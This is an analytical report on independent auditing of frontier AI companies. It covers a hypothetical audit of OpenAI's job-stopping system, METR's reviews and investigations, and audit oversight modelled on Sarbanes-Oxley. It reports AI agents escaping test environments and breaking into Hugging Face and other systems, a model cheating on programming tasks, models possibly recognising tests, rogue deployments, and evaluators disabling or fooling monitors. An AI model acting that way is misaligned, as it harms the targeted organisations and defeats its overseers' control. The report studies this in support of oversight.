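At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors have to establish that the company isn't leaving anything out. This is much harder than checking what it shows them, because a small hidden act can have large effects. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

Computing records can expose large secret training runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the auditors can account for all but 1 percent of them. If the other 1,000 chips ran at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days, they could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold in SB 53. The auditors could therefore rule out a secret training run above that threshold, but not a short round of extra training that removed a model's safeguards, which takes far less computing.

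Some tools might let auditors verify more while seeing fewer of a company's secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove mathematically how much computing a training run used without revealing anything else about it. A data diode, a device that lets information flow only one way, could send auditors a constant signal about what a data center was doing without giving attackers a route in.

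The proofs still need too much computing to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, have tried a related method in which the evaluator and the company each keep their data secret, but only on a small model that Anthropic wasn't selling.

### A worked example: stopping a job in 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's claim that no job can make progress more than 35 seconds after Control Room is ordered to stop it. The following audit of that claim is hypothetical, and all its test results are invented.

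Each research job, such as a training run or a test, registers with Control Room and gets an ID. When the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if the job has been ordered to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the engines refuse all requests if Control Room fails. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system uses a cache, a temporary store, to handle the huge number of requests.

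An auditor would first work out what the claim covers. It applies to research jobs, not the services customers use, which OpenAI can shut down by other means. It also covers only the model's output. The job's own program may keep running after the stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, so a command the model had already given might still take effect.

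Most importantly, the 35 seconds are measured from when someone gives the order, not from when the model misbehaves. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of the total time.

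In September, one stop took far longer. A model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the training job didn't stop automatically and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Control Room might have sped up the shutdown, but it wouldn't have resolved the staff's doubts about whether to order one.

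#### AAL-1

The auditor would ask for a description of the system, a signed statement from the manager responsible and records of recent stops. OpenAI might then set up 20 test jobs and let the auditor halt them. If the slowest took 31 seconds to stop, the auditor could report that nothing contradicted the claim. But 20 successful stops, all on jobs OpenAI chose, would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 14 percent of such stops fail.

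#### AAL-2

Over several months, the auditor would choose real jobs from OpenAI's register and decide when to halt them. The timing matters because engines cache permissions. If an engine stores each permission for 30 seconds before checking again, a stop order takes effect only at the next check, so one that arrives just after a check takes nearly 30 seconds. Orders sent at random moments would take about 15 seconds on average, and a handful of random tests could easily miss the worst case. The auditor would so send some orders immediately after a check and others when the system was busiest.

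Other tests would look for ways around the stop:

- Halt a job in the middle of a very long answer, in case the engine checks only at the beginning.
- Halt a job that uses several models on different engines, and confirm that they all stop.
- See whether the program behind a halted job can register again under a new ID and carry on.
- Switch off Control Room in a test environment, and confirm that the engines refuse every request.

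The auditor would also search for unregistered jobs. If OpenAI's computing records showed 10,000 chips running research models and the registered jobs accounted for only 9,700, OpenAI would have to explain the other 300. The auditor would also ask for the results of OpenAI's own searches for unregistered jobs. In interviews, the auditor would ask staff who can order a job stopped at night, and whether they hesitate because a false alarm could waste days of training.

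If all 300 test stops took less than 35 seconds, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of similar stops would fail. The auditor might also report that staff typically took 22 minutes to order a stop after an alert, which readers would probably find more useful. The auditor still couldn't rule out a group of chips missing from every record.

#### AAL-3

The claim gives a maximum, so one stop that took 50 seconds would disprove it, but even a large number of fast stops would not prove it. An AAL-3 auditor could also read the code for every way a job can get output. They might find that a stored permission always expires after 30 seconds and that no engine works for more than five seconds without checking that permission.

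The auditor would also receive a live record of every stop order and each engine's output, and an alert whenever OpenAI changed the software or added a data center. After a year, the auditor might conclude that all 1,140 stop orders had worked in time and that no job above an agreed size had run outside the system. That conclusion would depend on the live record being genuine.

#### AAL-4

An AAL-4 auditor would independently verify the live record. The auditor would require cryptographic proof that the chips were running the approved software, and separate teams would visit data centers at short notice to look for machines missing from the records. Another team would try to defeat the monitoring. If all of this worked, the auditors could conclude, as none can today, that a stop order takes effect even when the company is trying to cheat.

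The public has less evidence about Control Room than an AAL-1 audit would provide. CIOL reports that OpenAI hasn't released independent test results, the number of jobs stopped or the number of false alarms.

### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year. A large training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated checks would monitor a model's behavior and settings continuously.

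The auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on. The finding about Control Room might hold only for one version of the engine software and three named data centers. If OpenAI changed the cache, the finding would lapse until the auditors repeated their tests. If OpenAI opened a fourth data center, readers would know that the finding didn't cover it.

Auditors can check whether a company has replaced a model by comparing the model's answers over time. Suppose they ask it to name a color 1,000 times and it chooses blue 620 times. If the public version later chooses blue only 480 times in 1,000, the company has almost certainly changed something, because chance would rarely make the two counts differ by more than about 50. However, the model might choose the same colors even after the company relaxed a filter for dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers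 have done little work on detecting such changes from outside.

There is also no agreement on how large a change must be before a conclusion lapses. Regulators would face the same problem when deciding which updates need a new approval.

The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditors had confirmed was fair. Before publication, the company could correct factual errors, and the auditors would record its objections and how they dealt with each one.

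### The skills an audit team needs

The plan calls for expertise in AI testing, safety, security and governance. For the Control Room audit, the team would need an engineer who understands large computing clusters, a security tester good at getting around controls, a statistician to choose the samples, and someone who can tell when a manager is avoiding a question. They might not be able to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus was accurate, so an audit of biological risks would also need a biologist.

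Few organizations employ all these people, so Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor would also need to see the results of any security tests the company commissioned separately. Otherwise, the model testers might assume the security firm had checked how well the weights were protected, when it had checked only the office network.

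At the start of 2026, the plan estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. It suggests giving academics, including graduate students, extra training so that they can work on audits part-time. This could quickly add people to run tests, but it would help less with interviews and incident investigations, where experienced accountants or accident investigators may be more useful even if they know little about machine learning.

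### Objections to the plan

The largest companies could afford audits, but audits, like licenses, would burden small developers more. Any company would also lose staff time and might have to delay a release. Brundage and colleagues reply that automation should make audits cheaper, and that companies can use a lower level of audit where a mistake would do less harm. They concede that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow, which could cancel the savings. They also worry that careful companies will pay for audits while careless rivals don't, so they want governments to require audits of the AI that governments buy.

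A more serious problem is that an auditor who can see a company's training methods could leak them or take them to the next client. The plan's safeguards come from other industries. Auditors could work on site, as embedded evaluators would, and the company's secrets could be divided among different auditors. AI systems could also summarize documents that are too sensitive to share.

These measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but dividing the secrets among the auditors would make it harder to notice when two parts that are safe separately are unsafe together. Somebody on the team, probably the lead auditor, would have to see enough of everything to notice these combinations.

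Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI published principles for third-party assessments in September 2026. Under them, OpenAI and its assessors agree on clearly defined questions in advance, and legal, security and intellectual property constraints limit the assessors' access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. They also think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

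OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has a milder version of this rule. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, as Mowshowitz reported.

Another objection is that audits turn into box-ticking, as some financial audits have. Once a number becomes a target, people find ways to reach it without doing what it was meant to measure. If regulators rewarded companies for stopping jobs within 35 seconds, a company could hold stop orders in a queue and start timing only when they left it, which would shorten the official delay even though jobs took longer to stop.

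Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measurements, keep some tests secret and give skilled testers time to explore without a checklist. This should catch problems that a checklist would miss, but it would also make it harder to compare companies audited by different methods. To address this, they would sometimes have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access and see whether the conclusions match.

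Nobody has settled what auditors should measure companies against, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors can start with a company's own policies, existing laws and good industry practice. They accept that auditing can't replace proper standards, and mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private organizations work out how to stay below it. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. This body could produce standards faster than a legislature would, but the companies would be helping to write the rules for their own audits.

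No law or industry standard limits how long a company can take to stop a job, so an auditor can confirm that OpenAI stops one within 35 seconds but not that 35 seconds is fast enough. In that time, 10,000 copies of a model, each producing 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, could produce 35 million tokens. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do and what it has access to.

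## External safety reviews carried out so far

Since 2025, outsiders have reviewed some AI companies' safety work in depth, usually by checking a company's argument that a model is safe or by testing the model themselves. METR, the nonprofit whose evaluator found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, has done much of this reviewing.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using, posed very little risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic produced the report partly as practice for reports that its safety policy might later require.

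The report examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a future model or leaving a back door in the company's code. Anthropic based its reassurance mainly on three claims: that Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

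METR had about ten weeks to review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Anthropic shared a first draft on August 20 and the last version on October 26, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of raw test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers.

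METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written-out reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to follow the plan without writing it down. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that outside review can be useful, since METR's follow-up question led Anthropic to learn something about its own training.

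METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was over hidden reasoning. METR argued that Opus 4 might be unable to conceal a complicated plan, but that training could have taught it simple bad habits that it never needed to write out. METR also thought some of the evidence was irrelevant. For example, Anthropic had cited the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick as a sign of its limited abilities, but a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

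An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model, and it couldn't publish the answers to its list of assumptions.

A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. Anthropic also removed some technical details, mostly about training methods, from its own public report. METR read the removed passages and judged the deletions reasonable.

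### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Since a criminal could retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, OpenAI tried this itself before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in areas including biology and hacking. In the document accompanying the release, OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in its safety policy.

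METR reviewed the study's method rather than the model itself. OpenAI gave METR an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. METR (2025) described the scope as intentionally narrow. A recommendation counted only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

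Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already beaten human experts on the company's three other biology tests, so a high score on ProtocolQA could have decided whether gpt-oss counted as dangerous. After the review, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, which made the test of its worst-case ability more demanding. It also reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the original had overestimated their performance.

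OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight, apparently because METR considered the ninth only partly addressed. In it, METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for when a model is too dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were. This is a much bigger gap than a missing test, because METR could help OpenAI measure the model's abilities more accurately but couldn't check whether the results were below the thresholds.

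METR published its account on October 23, more than two months after the release. OpenAI had the right to approve the text and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the study's early draft and its published version. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions hadn't changed.

### Rivals testing each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic (2025) hoped the exercise would help an immature field develop and would expose blind spots, since companies often don't publish their testing methods. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, each company temporarily gave the other special access with some safety filters relaxed.

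PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. Anthropic also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worryingly willing to help with misuse. In simulated conversations, these two models gave detailed instructions on subjects such as making drugs and biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had a different weakness, refusing to answer up to 70 percent of questions when they were uncertain. OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-5, released after the tests, was substantially better in areas such as avoiding flattery of users, though OpenAI may have made those improvements without the tests.

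Rival companies are well qualified to test each other because they already have the staff and methods, and they have a reason to look for faults. But a company may go easy on a competitor that is about to publish results on that company's models. The tests covered only public models, so they couldn't reveal what Anthropic or OpenAI was using internally. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

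### Outside testing at the end of 2025

These reviews went much deeper than was usual at the time. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most testers had the same access to a model as any customer. They typically tested it once, and the company might then update it without inviting them back. Most tests measured what models could do or how they tended to behave, and few examined how companies made safety decisions. Some companies didn't name their testers. Brundage and colleagues considered METR's review of Anthropic one of the first audits at AAL-1, their lowest level.

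In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, set out its view of good practice in *Third-Party Assessments*. The paper describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a company's own work, as METR did for gpt-oss, test a model with their own methods, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with each other's models, or supply expertise the company lacks, as when a biologist helps design a test.

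The Forum acknowledges that each approach has limits. Someone who reviews only the design of a test won't notice a programming error that appears when it runs. A written safety argument describes how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works under attack. Hands-on attacks can reveal that difference, but the result depends heavily on the testers' skill, and the most dangerous method of attack may emerge only after release.

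The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to follow unexpected findings. The Forum's rule makes sense for a model's weights, which most reviewers never have to handle, but it works badly for questions about how a company trained its model, because nobody can know in advance which details will matter. METR would have made no progress on its question about training pressure if Anthropic had treated its first answer as all that METR needed.

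### Reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports

METR's next review of Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6, took three weeks instead of ten. Anthropic shared its new sabotage report on February 11, 2026, and METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. METR had asked more than two dozen questions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but this time it was uncertain about one of the company's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

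METR's main objections were that Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees to show what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and that the model had misbehaved in ways Anthropic's safety assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, METR found that the model cheated in more than 10 percent of its attempts. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code instead of about 10 percent.

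Anthropic revised its report on March 3, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The review couldn't have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because the model had already been in public use for weeks. METR counted those weeks of use as favorable evidence and said it would have been less confident without them. An auditor who had to reach a conclusion before release would not have had that evidence.

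Anthropic formally had more control over publication than in 2025, because it could veto the entire review. But it had let METR announce that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. In future, METR wants companies to have the right to remove confidential details and nothing else.

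METR was also concerned that Opus 4.6 might have recognized Anthropic's tests as tests. AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, which makes a good result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals. A safe model passes their test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognize the test passes 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.1 percent:

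(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.011

But if a dangerous model can recognize the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 4.7 percent, so the reviewers would learn little from a pass.

METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, from February 2026, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. The argument again relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research.

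METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, even after taking the company's planned corrections into account. A simple pass or fail would not have shown both findings.

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered events up to July 15. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (TheZvi, 2026), the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's report but hadn't when it came out. METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on October 20 and November 5. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had evaluated separately beforehand.

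### Internal models and a serious incident

In early 2026 METR also began examining companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

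This exercise avoided two of the weaknesses Brundage and colleagues had found. It covered models before the public could use them, and METR could repeat it on a schedule instead of waiting for each release. It also drew on the three weeks METR's evaluator spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, disabling or fooling the monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought the monitors would have caught the evaluator almost immediately if they had also covered the evaluator's notes. The same attack would have been much harder for an AI agent, which usually has to plan in writing that a monitor can read.

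In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. They too found several new vulnerabilities.

The closest review of a single incident followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher work in its offices for six days. They read AI agents' unedited reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

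OpenAI chose the seven questions the team would answer and limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. The team could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own account of the attack on the same day as METR's report. METR hadn't seen that account beforehand, so its investigation doesn't confirm it.

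METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI hadn't removed anything else important to METR's conclusions except where the text noted it. It also acknowledged that it had made some editing decisions considering the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again.

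Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* were divided. One argued that OpenAI had too much editorial control for the report to be called independent. Another complained that the team couldn't use the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers, so METR couldn't rerun the situation with small changes to find out what had caused the behavior. Others thought the report was still far better than an account from OpenAI alone.

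To its credit, OpenAI let the team return twice when METR found the data incomplete, which extended the review from a planned two days to six. That still wasn't enough time for three people to read so many long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI doing the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, though METR found no sign that the failure was deliberate.

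Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of several incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests. It agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. As of November 5, METR had not listed a report on these incidents among its publications.

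### Mythos, GPT-6 and Gemini

Outside reviews of the newest models have produced less public evidence. METR briefly tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The range is wide because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The test also measured only ability. METR's review of the February report on automated research explicitly didn't apply to Mythos Preview.

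*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological weapons for a later version of the model. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell below the higher of Anthropic's danger thresholds, but they thought the same testing would be too shallow for stronger models. They wanted more tests with human participants and an independent risk assessment for each major release.

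METR's list of publications includes a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but as of November 5 it had no entry named for GPT-6. The attack on OpenAI's monitoring is relevant to any model the company runs under those monitors, though it isn't a review of the model itself.

Google has tried a different arrangement with AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage co-founded. In August 2026 AVERI tested a Gemini model with questions that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. This stops a company from training its model to pass the test and the tester from leaking the model. The arrangement still depended partly on trusting Google, but it showed that such a test is possible on a major company's model. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), so the public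 learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

### How close these reviews come to AAL-2

None of these reviews fully meets the description of AAL-2, which calls for several months of work by accredited auditors who rely mainly on evidence they collect themselves. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports depended largely on documents and answers from the company. The Hugging Face investigation had excellent evidence about one incident but lasted only six days. AVERI's test of Gemini covered a model, not a company.

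METR's study of internal models at four companies came closest. METR calls it the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development, but its progress report doesn't give the study an assurance level. METR still relied on the companies' word for at least one important point, that they hadn't deliberately trained the models' written reasoning to look clear. This was part of METR's case that monitors could trust that reasoning. An AAL-2 auditor would want to check the claim against the training records, especially since Anthropic's first answer about training pressure in 2025 had needed correcting.

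## Who hires and who checks the auditors

METR has been able to examine AI companies only because they agreed to it. In September 2026 six companies promised to use outside auditors routinely, but each can choose and pay its own. Accounting firms have long been chosen and paid by the companies they audit. After this arrangement failed badly in 2001, Congress created a body to check those auditors.

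### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is part of SpaceX, and a White House statement in December listed SpaceX instead of xAI.

The accord followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

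The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
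- An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Banks organize their financial controls in much the same way, but the law requires them to. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

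The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

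Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor had not yet read any documents. The auditor would also start work a month before the company had to have the minimum standards in place.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, added that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm for two weeks to confirm that its alarms are switched on, another could give a team of specialists a year and access to every log, and both would have kept the same promise. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain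 from stricter rules about who can perform them, but the text of the accord plainly lacks these definitions.

### The firms hired so far

OpenAI has named four outside organizations and says their work supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro describes their assignments. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training to help debug them.

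Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. That is closer to consulting than auditing, and a firm that helped fix a model would be a poor choice to judge it later. None of the four seems to have the job the accord's third layer describes, which is to assess OpenAI's controls as a whole.

Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture would fail that test. Anthropic accepts that the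 standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

It isn't publicly clear whom Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have hired, if anyone.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both payments at risk.

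Andersen's employees shredded documents about Enron as investigators began examining the company. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its staff and clients.

Before Enron, the accounting profession mostly supervised itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a passing report. Deloitte's reviewers had the expertise, but each big firm knew that another would soon review it, so none had much reason to be harsh.

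Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, a public company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors must hire and supervise the firm. The executives who prepared the accounts no longer choose who checks them. Auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the firm can't audit that client for a year.

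Like the audit committee in Sarbanes-Oxley, the accord's board committee is meant to oversee the auditors, but it isn't required to hire them. The accord also has nothing like Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on auditors selling other services.

### The board that inspects accounting firms

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that Brundage and colleagues would copy for AI. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a US public company, and about 1,500 firms have done so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on the auditors it inspects for money.

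The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the auditors' working papers. If a retailer reported $80 million of goods in 30 warehouses, and the auditor visited two and found one count short, the inspector would ask why two were enough, how the auditor chose them, and what the auditor did about the shortfall.

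In 2024 inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest US firms the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. These figures don't mean the accounts were wrong, and they overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors pick audits that are more likely to have problems. Still, they are high for a profession with detailed standards, licensed staff and two decades of inspections, none of which AI auditors have yet.

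The board publishes part of each inspection report, but it withholds criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls for a year and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. An overseer of AI auditors could use the same rule for security weaknesses, which an attacker might exploit if the overseer published them immediately.

The board can also fine firms and bar them from auditing public companies. It imposed more than $35 million in penalties in 2024, including $25 million on KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had shared answers to training exams. In 2019, the SEC fined KPMG's US firm $50 million. The firm had hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check, and improved the paperwork for some of those audits. An AI overseer with a small staff would face the same danger, since a single departing employee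 might know which tests the overseer planned to repeat.

There is good evidence that inspections improve audits. Some countries refused for years to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used this to compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

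The board had roughly 900 employees and a budget of about $400 million in 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because it broke the rules for budget bills. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC later approved a budget of about $362 million for 2026. Supporters of abolition argued that the board duplicated work the SEC could do more cheaply. Critics have also long complained that the board punishes poor paperwork more than bad judgment.

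A 2010 Supreme Court decision made it easier for the SEC to remove members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and the SEC has since replaced the board's leaders after changes of president. An AI overseer set up the same way would be independent of the AI companies but not of the White House.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies still pay their own auditors, an arrangement Sarbanes-Oxley did not change. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), reports an experiment that tested what happens when companies don't.

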